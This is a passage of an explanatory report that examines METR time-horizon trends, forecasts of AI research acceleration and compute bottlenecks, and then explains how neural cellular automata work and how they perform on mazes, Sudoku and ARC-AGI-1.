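The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can keep running, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to a freelancer's on the first day than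 to an experienced employee's.

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors at METR (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months.

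### Extrapolating to a month of work

A person working full time puts in about 167 hours a month. If the trend continues, the time until the horizon reaches that length is

$$3.6 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{27}\right) \approx 3.6 \times 2.63 \approx 9.5 \text{ months}$$

which means around September 2027. The date depends heavily on both the starting horizon and the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that one plausible kind of error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table applies that factor to the 27-hour figure, and also shows the result if progress returned to its pace before 2025.

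| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 14 months | 27 months |
| 27 hours | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months |

Human completion times are especially uncertain for long tasks, because few people have done them under test conditions. As of January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The doubling time looks more reliable, because it changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, that analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

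The extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easy to achieve. For longer tasks, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. This moderately supports the extrapolation, but it is weak evidence about 167-hour tasks, which are well beyond most of the data.

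Even if the date is right, a 50% chance of finishing a month's work is too low for most employers. On the simplified curve above, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a quarter as long as those it completes 50% of the time. Reaching an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would take two more doublings, or about seven more months.

The most questionable assumption is that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary jobs. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most work involves other people and goals that nobody has fully defined. In METR's follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work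 may not have sped up as much.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

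A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison at 80% reliability and finds that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's agents handle in practice, and 41 times longer than those Google's handle. These ratios are rough because they rely on converting a general capability score into a time horizon, and because some of the tasks researchers give an AI may be impossible. But even a much smaller gap would mean that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how much of a job an AI can take over.

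AI does worse still when a task requires judgement. One of METR's November tests asked models to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which is work METR's staff do themselves. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests are narrow, and METR's staff were judging work in their own speciality, where their standards are presumably high. Still, it is striking that systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis did not produce one useful evaluation.

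### Whether AI could find what is missing

The best evidence so far that current approaches are sufficient for research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

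Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on a feedback loop that could weaken at any of the stages Davidson (2026) describes in *Updates from METR report*: better models do more research work, the extra work increases total research effort, and that effort produces better models.

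Compute for experiments is one likely constraint. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up a fraction f of the time in a research project, and AI makes everything else s times faster. The project as a whole then speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

If f is 0.4 and s is 10, the project goes 2.2 times as fast. But even if AI did all the other work instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 2.5. A laboratory could therefore double its pace without noticing a bottleneck and still be close to a hard limit. Davidson similarly concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that one could still appear a little later. AI could raise the limit by choosing more informative experiments or making them cheaper, but AI systems that do research also need compute. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at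 OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

This constraint could be especially serious in the search for a new paradigm. Davidson points out that some algorithms may show their advantage only at a large scale. If the missing method is one of these, thousands of small experiments could all fail to show its advantage, and testing it properly would take compute away from models that already work.

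Results are easier to judge in AI research than in most sciences because researchers can test a new method on the same benchmarks as existing ones. But benchmarks tend to favour methods that people have already spent years refining. In Zahavy's history of general relativity, Einstein's theory became more complicated before it became simpler. An automated physicist that aimed for quick improvement might instead have patched Newton's theory by positing an extra planet. Similarly, an automated AI researcher that seeks higher scores might keep patching the transformer when it should replace it.

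Choosing the question is probably the hardest step for current systems. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof, but they may not know for years whether a research direction was worth pursuing. The useless evaluation designs may reflect this difficulty, because designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring. The difficulty matters less if people can test for what current systems lack, such as the ability to remember next week what they learned today, because AI systems can then try many solutions and keep the ones that work. If nobody yet knows what to test for, people may have to find the question first.

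## How neural cellular automata work, and why some propose them as a substrate for intelligence

If the transformer needs replacing, one candidate is the neural cellular automaton (NCA), which is less like a language model than most of the alternatives. It has no attention and no central controller, and many examples have only about 10,000 parameters. Some researchers propose NCAs as a substrate for intelligence, meaning the medium in which thinking would happen, just as the brain's thinking happens in networks of neurons.

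### From the Game of Life to a learned rule

NCAs are a learned version of cellular automata, grids in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. In the best-known example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life from 1970, every cell is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A row of three live cells therefore keeps flipping between horizontal and vertical:

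```
. . .       . # .
# # #  ->   . # .
. . .       . # .
```

The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. The cells at the ends have one each and die, while the cells above and below the middle have three each and come alive. Other patterns crawl across the grid, although nothing in the rule refers to movement.

Conway designed this rule by hand, which is difficult because a grid like this has 2^512 possible rules, or about 10^154 (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026, *A New Kind of Network?*). In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) replaced the handwritten rule with a small neural network, so that training could find the rule.

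Each of their cells holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour and one its opacity, which marks whether the cell is part of the pattern. The other 12 have no fixed meaning, and the trained rule can use them as signals between cells.

At every step, each cell collects 48 numbers: its own 16, and for each of those, how steeply the value changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the surrounding 3 × 3 block. A network with 128 hidden units turns these into 16 proposed changes, Δx. Every cell uses the same network, which has about 8,300 parameters. The new state is

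$$x(t+1) = x(t) + m\cdot\Delta x$$

where m is 1 or 0 with equal probability, drawn separately for each cell. On average, then, half the cells skip any given step. Mordvintsev and colleagues added this random firing because a self-organising system should not depend on a shared clock. Finally, the program resets a cell to zero unless it or one of its neighbours has an opacity above 0.1, so a pattern can grow only outwards from its existing cells.

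### One cell, one update

To follow a single update, suppose each cell holds only its opacity and the network has two hidden units instead of 128. The middle cell of this block is at the left edge of a growing pattern, and everything further left is empty.

```
0.0   0.0   0.2
0.0   0.1   0.3
0.0   0.1   0.4
```

The horizontal slope is the right column minus the left column, with the middle row counted twice, which gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2. The vertical slope is the bottom row minus the top row, with the middle column counted twice, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. The network therefore receives 0.1 (the cell's own opacity), 1.2 and 0.4.

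Suppose that after training, the first hidden unit computes half the horizontal slope minus the cell's opacity, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The second computes the vertical slope minus the horizontal slope, which is −0.8, so it outputs zero, as hidden units do when their result is negative. If the network's output, Δx, is 0.4 times the first unit's output plus 0.3 times the second's, then Δx = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.2.

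The cell's opacity rises to 0.3 if m is 1 and stays at 0.1 if m is 0. At 0.3 the cell is above the threshold, so the empty cells to its left can start to grow at the next step. Information moves at most one cell per step, so it takes at least 20 steps to get from the centre of a 40 × 40 pattern to its edge.

### Training a pattern to grow and heal

Mordvintsev and colleagues began each training run with one seed cell on an empty grid. They ran the automaton for between 64 and 96 steps and compared the result with a target picture, such as a lizard emoji. An algorithm then traced the error back through all the steps and adjusted the shared network. This is called unrolled training because it treats 64 uses of one small network like a single network 64 layers deep. It takes a lot of memory because the computer must keep every intermediate grid until the end. *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*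 (2026) says this memory use and slow local communication mostly limited early NCAs to toy problems, and that a more efficient training method has since helped.

The first models grew the right picture but often lost it when they ran for longer than in training. Some patterns died away and others never stopped growing. Training through much longer runs would have used too much memory, so the researchers kept a pool of 1,024 grids, which all started as seeds. For each training step they drew 32 grids from the pool, replaced the worst with a fresh seed, ran the automaton and put the results back. A grid could go through this many times, so the rule learned to maintain a finished picture as well as to grow one.

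The last change was to erase random circles from some of the better grids before each training step. These models regrew missing parts much more reliably, even after rectangular cuts, which were absent from training. No cell stores the whole picture or its own position in it. But cells beside a hole have different surroundings from those in the finished pattern, and the rule changes their states back towards that pattern. The repair then spreads inwards as new cells come alive. The picture has become an attractor, a state the system returns to after a disturbance.

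### Local communication and robustness

The most practical argument for NCAs is that they could run on simple, efficient hardware. Mordvintsev and colleagues imagined a grid of tiny computers, each with about 10 kilobytes of permanent memory and 256 bytes of working memory, though they called this speculation. In *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), Béna, Goodman and colleagues argue that hardware built for NCAs could save energy as brains do, by storing and processing information in the same place and communicating mostly over short distances. Conventional computers store data in one place and process it in another, and moving it back and forth increasingly limits them.

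An NCA might need less computation than full attention because each cell reads only itself and its eight neighbors. By a rough count, full attention on a 100 × 100 grid compares 100 million pairs of cells in every layer, while one NCA step reads about 90,000 cell states. A signal needs 99 steps to cross the grid, which brings the total to about 9 million reads, still far fewer than the comparisons in one attention layer. But the steps have to run one after another, so a problem that links distant parts of the grid will be slow to solve.

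Béna and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary graphics card and did not measure energy use. *Smart Cellular Bricks*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes hundreds of physical bricks that each run the same NCA and together work out what kind of shape they form, although no brick has any global information. This is evidence that decentralised computation works outside a simulation, but not that it saves energy.

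The evidence for robustness is better, because the regrowth experiments test it directly. *Neural cellular automata*, a review from Tufts University (Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez, 2025), collects further examples, including a simulated swimmer that keeps moving after losing a large share of its actuators. However, an NCA can restore a shape without fully restoring its function. In another set of experiments, damaged soft robots regrew up to 99% of their original structure, but in some cases recovered only 67% of their ability to move.

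### The comparison with living tissue

Hartl and colleagues make the most ambitious argument for NCAs, starting from biology. Living things solve problems at many levels at once: cells regulate their own chemistry, tissues heal wounds and whole animals find food. Hartl and colleagues call this a "multiscale competency architecture" and believe that evolution reached high intelligence by combining parts that were already competent. In their view, LLMs don't use this principle, because an artificial neuron is only a filter and learning happens only in the network as a whole. An NCA, by contrast, has a network in every cell.

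The contrast is weaker than it sounds. In a standard NCA, all cells share one set of weights, which stays fixed after training, so an individual cell does not learn either. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in a text. The clearest differences are that an NCA cell exchanges information only with its neighbours, and that an NCA reuses one small network at every step instead of passing data through many different layers. A standard NCA also has only one level, the cell. Some newer versions stack grids of different resolutions, but Hartl and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to connect the levels is unclear.

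The review also acknowledges that NCAs are hard to train, struggle to store more than one target pattern, scale poorly, and remain toy models of biology. In molecular design, they are still somewhat worse than the best transformer and diffusion models. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the same laboratory, argues that transformers, diffusion models and NCAs all carry out processes like those of living systems. If so, similarity to life is not a strong reason to choose NCAs over transformers.

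### A general-purpose computer made of cells

Another argument is that NCAs could carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Mathematicians have proved that the Game of Life is universal in this sense, given a large enough grid and the right starting pattern. People have built working computers inside it, but doing so took great effort. Béna and colleagues want to use training instead to produce a general-purpose computer in an automaton whose cells hold continuous values.

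Some neural cellular automata divide each cell's state into a part that holds the data and changes during a run, and a part that stays fixed and acts as "hardware". The rule shared by all cells uses the fixed part to determine whether a cell belongs to an input or an output area and which task the grid is performing. The same rule can then multiply two matrices with one hardware setting and rotate a matrix with another, much as the same laws of physics operate in different circuits.

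Training produced a single rule that could copy, multiply, transpose and rotate small matrices. The system adapted to a new task about twice as fast when the researchers trained only the hardware and kept the rule fixed. They also chained operations by swapping the hardware between stages. In one example, they copied a matrix into two corners of the grid, multiplied the copies and rotated the result.

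The most demanding test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a simple conventional classifier. Its 784 × 10 table of weights was too large for the NCA, so they split the calculation into 8 × 8 blocks, had the NCA multiply them and combined the results. The original classifier identified 84% of the digits correctly and the NCA version about 60%, because small errors built up across the blocks. That is still far better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the NCA did only the multiplication, using weights learned by the conventional classifier.

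Béna and colleagues call these results a first step and do not claim to have built a universal machine.

### Why universality settles little

Being universal in principle also gives NCAs no advantage over transformers. Spitznagel and Keuper cite a formal proof that networks of the kind used in NCAs are equivalent to cellular automata, so a suitable NCA can copy the Game of Life's rule exactly and inherit its universality without any training. Theorists have proved comparable results for transformers, under idealised assumptions such as unlimited precision and unlimited room for intermediate steps.

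The practical questions are whether training finds a program that solves the problem and how much compute the search takes. Zhechev and Walas (2026) ran the best test of this so far in *NCPU*, where they trained NCAs to do exact digital logic. They represented each bit as a disc of cells, all set to +1 or all set to −1, with the inputs on the left of the grid and the outputs on the right. The NCA had to transform the information while carrying it from one side to the other. They trained a separate model for each task, usually ten times from different random starting points.

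| Task | Average training steps to first reach 100% accuracy |
|---|---|
| AND gate | 49 |
| XOR gate | 85 |
| Half-adder (adds two bits) | 366 |
| 8-bit adder, inputs in two columns | 5,142 |
| 8-bit adder, inputs in one column | no success in 20,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic unit with eight operations | no success in 600,000 (one run) |

Two of the models trained to add made only seven and six mistakes across all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Models trained on numbers of up to three bits got at least 98% of the output bits right on 8-bit numbers. They seem to have learned a general method, in which a carry travels as a wave at about 3.5 steps per bit. When Zhechev and Walas switched off one hidden channel in an 8-bit model, it still got 90% of additions without a carry right, but only 18% of those that passed a carry through three or more bits.

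Learning depended heavily on the set-up. The 8-bit adder failed to learn within the time allowed when the same inputs were arranged in one column instead of two. The reset rule for empty cells, which helps patterns grow, almost always prevented the gates from learning because it wiped out signals crossing the grid. The arithmetic unit got 99.7% of its main result bits right, but for three of its eight operations it did no better than chance on the carry bit. These are very small programs, since an engineer can build an 8-bit adder from about 40 logic gates.

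The adders also lost correct answers when they ran for longer than they had in training, where runs lasted 64 to 128 steps. Zhechev and Walas tested four of them for longer, and by step 256, three had kept only between 2% and 69% of their correct answers. So NCAs are not automatically robust. The growing patterns became stable only after training for stability, which the researchers name as a next step for their adders.

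### Petri Dish NCA and open-ended development

Sakana AI is interested in NCAs for a different reason, as a way to search for systems that keep growing more complex. Evolution has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, whereas most AI training stops once a system reaches a fixed target. Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata* describes the search for such "open-ended complexification" as a guiding goal of artificial life research.

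In *Petri Dish NCA*, Zhang, Risi and Darlow put up to 15 different NCAs, each with up to about 500,000 parameters, on one grid of 256 × 256 cells. Each NCA is trained only to occupy as much of the grid as possible, and its training continues throughout the simulation. When two NCAs propose changes to the same cell, the program compares each one's "attack" numbers with the other's "defence" numbers and converts the resulting strengths into shares. Strengths of 1 and 0, for example, give shares of 73% and 27%, ignoring the background environment. An NCA whose share falls below a threshold loses the cell.

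The simulations produced spiral waves, shifting borders and pairs of NCAs whose territories grew and shrank together, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as signs of cooperation. They describe the results as preliminary and present open-ended development as a hypothesis. Their evidence is mostly selected images and videos, plus a graph of territory sizes over time.

Later work suggests the interesting behaviour is fragile. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that Petri Dish NCA often froze, dissolved into noise or became dominated by a single NCA. They added an outer search that ran 30 worlds in parallel and regularly replaced the least novel quarter with altered copies of the best. Several NCAs then coexisted throughout the runs, and new patterns were still appearing after hundreds of rounds. Some variety was to be expected because the search rewarded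 it, but sustaining it for that long is harder.

In *Digital Ecosystems*, Darlow reports that neighbouring NCAs shared territory in fine checkerboard patterns. But this version rewarded balanced populations and reseeded any NCA that had almost died out, so its design encouraged coexistence. Darlow presents several of the findings as observations from single runs. None of these experiments gave the NCAs a problem to solve beyond holding territory, so we can learn very little from the results about intelligence in the sense that matters for AGI.

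### What the proponents claim about AGI

None of these researchers claims that NCAs alone would lead to AGI. Hartl and colleagues come closest in their 2025 review. They note that prominent AI researchers want architectures beyond the transformer, and call NCAs "a potential solution to this architectural gap", but they also recommend combining NCAs with ideas from diffusion models, world models and evolutionary search. Berdica and colleagues mention a belief that open-ended innovation is essential for superhuman AI, which is a claim about the goal rather than NCAs in particular. Béna and colleagues hope for efficient analogue computers, and Zhechev and Walas say explicitly that they do not aim to move all computation to NCAs.

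Researchers have shown that NCAs can repair themselves, perform small exact calculations and simulate ecosystems. Their larger hopes depend on scale, and Chinchilla has about 140,000 times as many parameters as even the Petri Dish models. NCAs could also prove useful as components of larger systems, which would support the view that current approaches are sufficient with additions. None of the experiments above tests reasoning. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (September 2026), Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether NCAs could reason through many steps, and set out to test this on visual puzzles.

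## Neural cellular automata on mazes, Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1

The best evidence so far that NCAs can reason comes from Etcheverry and colleagues at Google, who trained NCAs with between 10,000 and 3.5 million parameters to find out whether reasoning needs long-range communication, such as the attention that links distant positions in a transformer. The NCAs solved enormous mazes, most of a set of very hard Sudokus and nearly half the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Many puzzles therefore don't need long-range communication, but networks with it do better on some of the same tests, sometimes with much less computation.

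### Early attempts on ARC-AGI-1

Two groups tried NCAs on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025. Both trained a new NCA from scratch for each task, using only that task's few examples. Xu and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, started from 400 public training tasks. They left out 138 that change the grid size, which their NCAs could not do, and 90 whose test grids contain a colour missing from the examples. The NCAs had about 10,000 parameters each and solved 23 of the remaining 172 tasks, or 13%.

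In one striking success, an NCA trained on a few small grids could draw a spiral on a 100 × 100 grid, because each cell only has to continue the line next to it. The usual failure was overfitting. On 95 tasks the NCAs matched the examples almost perfectly, yet they solved only about a dozen of them. They also did poorly when information had to travel far, since cells often settled on an output before it reached them.

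In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) got similar results on harder tasks. Their best NCA solved 12.9% of 262 public evaluation tasks, and 16.1% with a larger hidden layer. They compared this with 10.3% for GPT-4.5, and reported costs per task of about $0.0004 for the NCA and $0.29 for GPT-4.5. The comparison unfairly favors the NCAs because GPT-4.5 was tested on a different, unpublished set of tasks, and the NCA cost covers only electricity while the GPT-4.5 cost is a commercial price.

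### Small networks that refine their answers

Google mainly compared its results with those of other small networks that apply the same weights repeatedly, most of which let distant cells communicate directly. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, drew attention to this approach. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built it from two modules. A fast module updates several times while a slow one stays fixed, then the slow module updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. They took the idea from the brain, where some areas work on slower timescales than others. HRM has 27 million parameters and does all its intermediate work internally, without writing a chain of thought.

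Wang and colleagues also introduced two tests that Google later used. Sudoku-Extreme contains puzzles on which a good solving program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. Maze-Hard contains 30 × 30 mazes whose shortest route is more than 110 steps. Each test comes with only 1,000 training examples. HRM solved 55% of the Sudokus and 74.5% of the mazes, while a plain transformer of the same size solved none. On ARC-AGI-1, HRM scored 40.3%, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at 34.5%.

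ARC Prize then investigated where the ARC score came from, and *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) summarises the findings. The two-speed design raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Most of the gain came from a training method called deep supervision, which raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. The network makes an attempt, training corrects its weights, and the network continues from where it left off, up to 16 times per puzzle. It therefore gets a lot of practice at improving an unfinished answer.

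How HRM learns ARC tasks also makes its score less surprising. Wang and colleagues trained it on the example pairs from both the training and evaluation tasks, and gave each puzzle its own learned label. At test time HRM received the label and the new grid, solved 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle and submitted the two most common answers. The rules allow this, because the examples are there to learn from. But HRM has to train on a new puzzle's examples, and cannot work out the rule just by looking at them, as a person or a language model does.

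Jolicoeur-Martineau's own network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), drops the hierarchy. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. One small network updates the notes six times, then updates the answer once, and repeats this cycle three times before each round of deep supervision. The network has two layers, but over 16 rounds the data passes through the equivalent of 672 layers.

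With 7 million parameters or fewer, TRM beat HRM on all the tests, scoring 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, 85.3% on Maze-Hard and 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. It won the top paper award in the *ARC Prize 2025* competition. Doubling the number of layers while keeping the total depth about the same cut its Sudoku score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when there are only 1,000 examples, but says there is no theory yet to explain why recursion helps so much. The best design also varied by puzzle. The version that scored 87.4% on Sudoku had no attention and solved none of the mazes.

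Etcheverry and colleagues point out that deep supervision resembles the pool of half-finished grids used to train NCAs. This shared feature of their training may explain more of these networks' success than their resemblance to a brain or living tissue does.

### What Google added to the basic NCA

The earliest NCAs grew a picture from a single seed. Google's version starts from the puzzle grid instead. Some of each cell's numbers hold the input, such as a wall or a Sudoku clue, and the NCA cannot change them. Others hold the cell's current answer, and the rest have no fixed use, as before. The program can also calculate a confidence level for each cell from how strongly its numbers favour one answer over the others.

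Etcheverry and colleagues also changed how a cell reads its neighbours. The original NCA measured slopes with a fixed formula, whereas the maze NCA learns how to combine the nine cells in each 3 × 3 block. For Sudoku, the team first tried ordinary attention within the block, but the attention weights came to depend only on the cells' positions, not their contents. The team therefore learned those weights directly, which made training faster and the results more accurate. The weights vary across the board, so the Sudoku NCA does not apply exactly the same rule everywhere, and adding cells is not enough to enlarge its grid.

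In training, the team kept the pool of half-finished grids and the random erasures from earlier work. They also added random noise to the cells' numbers and, partway through, replaced the puzzle with a different one so that the NCA had to keep checking its input and could not rely on its earlier results.

### Mazes 500 times larger than in training

Mazes suit NCAs because a purely local rule can solve them. For example, the rule could close any open cell that has only one open neighbour, unless that cell is an endpoint (A or B).

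```
Start             After 1 step      After 2 steps
# # # # # # #     # # # # # # #     # # # # # # #
# A . . . B #     # A . . . B #     # A . . . B #
# # # . # # #     # # # . # # #     # # # # # # #
# # # . # # #     # # # # # # #     # # # # # # #
# # # # # # #     # # # # # # #     # # # # # # #
```

The dead end fills in from its tip, and only the route from A to B remains. Given enough steps, this works on a maze of any size that has a single route. The trained NCA does something similar. Activity spreads along all the corridors at once, then waves travel back from the dead ends and erase them.

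The maze NCA has about 10,000 parameters and trained for three minutes on 9 × 9 mazes. It then solved all 1,000 test mazes of 201 × 201 cells, which have about 500 times the area of the training mazes. DeepThink, an earlier recurrent network with 784,000 parameters, solved 74%. DeepThink ran for fewer steps and might have improved with more, but it had already used 44 times as much computation as the NCA.

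This result differs sharply from the Tower of Hanoi experiments, in which language models' accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. One large maze takes the NCA more than 400 million cell updates, so if mistakes were permanent, even an error rate of one in a million would ruin every run. The NCA succeeds because later updates can correct earlier mistakes. The team tested this by wiping circular patches of a large maze halfway through a run, and the NCA restored them and finished.

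### Sudoku, parallel trials and pruning

Sudoku is a harder test of local communication because a digit in one corner of the board limits cells at the far end of its row. The table shows the results for mazes and Sudoku. PTRM is a version of TRM that can make many randomised attempts, and AKOrN is a network of artificial oscillators. In Sudoku-OOD, the training puzzles have at least 31 clues and the test puzzles have as few as 17.

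| Test | Network | Parameters | One run | Many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 201 × 201 | NCA | 10,000 | 100% | not needed |
| | DeepThink | 784,000 | 74.0% | not reported |
| Maze-Hard | NCA | 41,000 | 86.6% | 89.2% (128 runs) |
| | PTRM | 7 million | 83.8% | 86.7% (100 runs) |
| Sudoku-OOD | NCA | 160,000 | 66.1% | 98.5% (2,048 runs) |
| | AKOrN | 3 million | 51.7% | 89.5% (4,096 runs) |
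| Sudoku-Extreme | NCA | 603,000 | 75.6% | 92.7% (512 runs) |
| | PTRM | 5 million | 87.3% | 98.8% (100 runs) |

The scores on Maze-Hard understate how many mazes the networks solve. These mazes often have several equally short routes, and an answer counts only if it matches the one a particular search algorithm chose. The NCA's score rose to 96.2% when both its training and test routes came from a simpler algorithm.

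Running an NCA many times helps because one run may get stuck on a board with two conflicting digits while another finds the solution. Runs differ because the starting numbers are partly random and each cell randomly skips about a fifth of its updates. After the runs, the program submits the board with the highest average confidence.

Many of these runs reach the same board, so finishing all of them wastes computation. Etcheverry and colleagues therefore stop at regular checkpoints and group together the runs whose boards are identical. They keep at most three runs from each group, then cut the total number of runs in half, favouring a variety of boards. If a run has m equal stages, with a cut between each stage and the next, the cost as a share of the full cost is

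$$\frac{2 - 2^{-(m-1)}}{m}$$

With four stages, for example, 512 runs become 256, then 128, then 64. The average is 240, so the search takes 47% of the computation it would need without pruning. With eight stages it takes 25%, and the time to process 110,000 puzzles fell from 18.4 hours to 4.6.

Pruning is most useful when computation is scarce. At one small budget, running every attempt for 64 steps solved 25.6% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, while pruning in eight stages and letting the survivors run for 256 steps solved 81.7%. At larger budgets, pruning made little difference to accuracy.

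Even with 512 runs, the NCA scored 6 points below PTRM on Sudoku-Extreme and used slightly more computation, though it had an eighth as many parameters. An NCA can therefore solve very hard Sudokus despite its locality, but locality seems to make the search less efficient.

### Which ingredients mattered

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. NCAs trained without the pool of half-finished grids, or without the disturbances, did much worse on puzzles harder than those they had trained on. This fits the maze results, because an NCA trained only on steady progress towards a solution gets no training in recovering from mistakes.

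Randomly skipping updates also mattered, especially in Sudoku. Etcheverry and colleagues suggest that this randomness helps by breaking ties between cells in the same situation. For example, suppose two cells in the same row both hold a 5, and each could hold a 7 instead. If both update at once, they may both switch to 7 and still conflict, whereas updating only one removes the conflict.

Adding noise while the model solved a puzzle also raised its score slightly, from 97% to 98.5% on Sudoku-OOD and from 91.9% to 92.7% on Sudoku-Extreme. Most computer systems need protection from noise, so a design that benefits from it could be useful on cheap or unreliable hardware.

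### What locality costs

Signals move only one cell per step, so they need at least 200 steps to cross a grid 201 cells wide. The large mazes took far longer, and the team ran the automaton on them for 13,000 steps. Walls force signals to follow the corridors, and a winding corridor can be many times longer than a straight line. The waves also have to travel back from the dead ends.

On 679 of the Maze-Hard puzzles that both networks solved, the NCA took 42 steps on average to settle on the right route, and TRM took about 3. Each NCA step takes so little computation that a full run still used about 250 times less than TRM's. But the steps have to happen in order, so an NCA can still be slow even when it uses less computation.

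Some of the remaining work is unnecessary because settled cells keep updating. When the team halved the update rate of confident cells on the large mazes, the NCA needed 29% more steps but about 30% fewer cell updates. After damage, it needed about half as many updates to repair the maze and finish. These savings would matter most on hardware in which idle cells use no power. The team's software calculates every cell's update and discards those it does not need, and the team did not measure energy use.

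The drawback of locality is clearest in visual Sudoku, where the input is a 256 × 256 pixel picture with handwritten digits and every pixel is a cell. The NCA must recognise the digits, solve the puzzle and draw the completed board, although each cell can read only a 3 × 3 patch. An NCA with 2.1 million parameters solved 87.8% of easy puzzles but only 18.9% of hard ones. Training took about three days on 64 of Google's AI machines, which is a lot of hardware for such a small network, and sometimes became unstable. The team says it did not optimise this experiment, so the score could probably improve.

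### Half of ARC-AGI-1

For ARC-AGI-1, Etcheverry and colleagues trained one NCA on many tasks, unlike the two groups in 2025. Each task has its own learned list of numbers, which the program copies into every cell. Given the same grid with different lists, the NCA applies different rules, such as filling the enclosed areas or the open ones, so the list works like an instruction. But like HRM, the NCA has to train on a new task's examples to obtain this instruction, rather than just take them as input. This training takes 10,000 further steps per task.

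The NCA then runs 64 times on each of 51 versions of the test grid, which are made by rotating, reflecting and recolouring it. The two most common of the 3,264 answers become its two attempts. A single run scored 28.3%, and the full procedure scored 48.8%. The right answer was among the 64 most common ones for 60.3% of the tasks, so for about 12% of tasks the NCA found the solution but it wasn't one of the top two.

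The best comparison is with LoopViT (Shu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for the same puzzles. LoopViT also passes the grid repeatedly through the same weights, but each pass combines attention across the whole grid with an operation on 3 × 3 blocks, which the paper compares to a cellular automaton's rule. Google based its ARC training on LoopViT's, so differences in training explain less of the gap than they would for HRM or TRM. The last column excludes the cost of training.

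| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | Trillions of operations per test grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | not reported |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 3,800 |
| NCA | 3.5 million | 48.8% | 2,400 |
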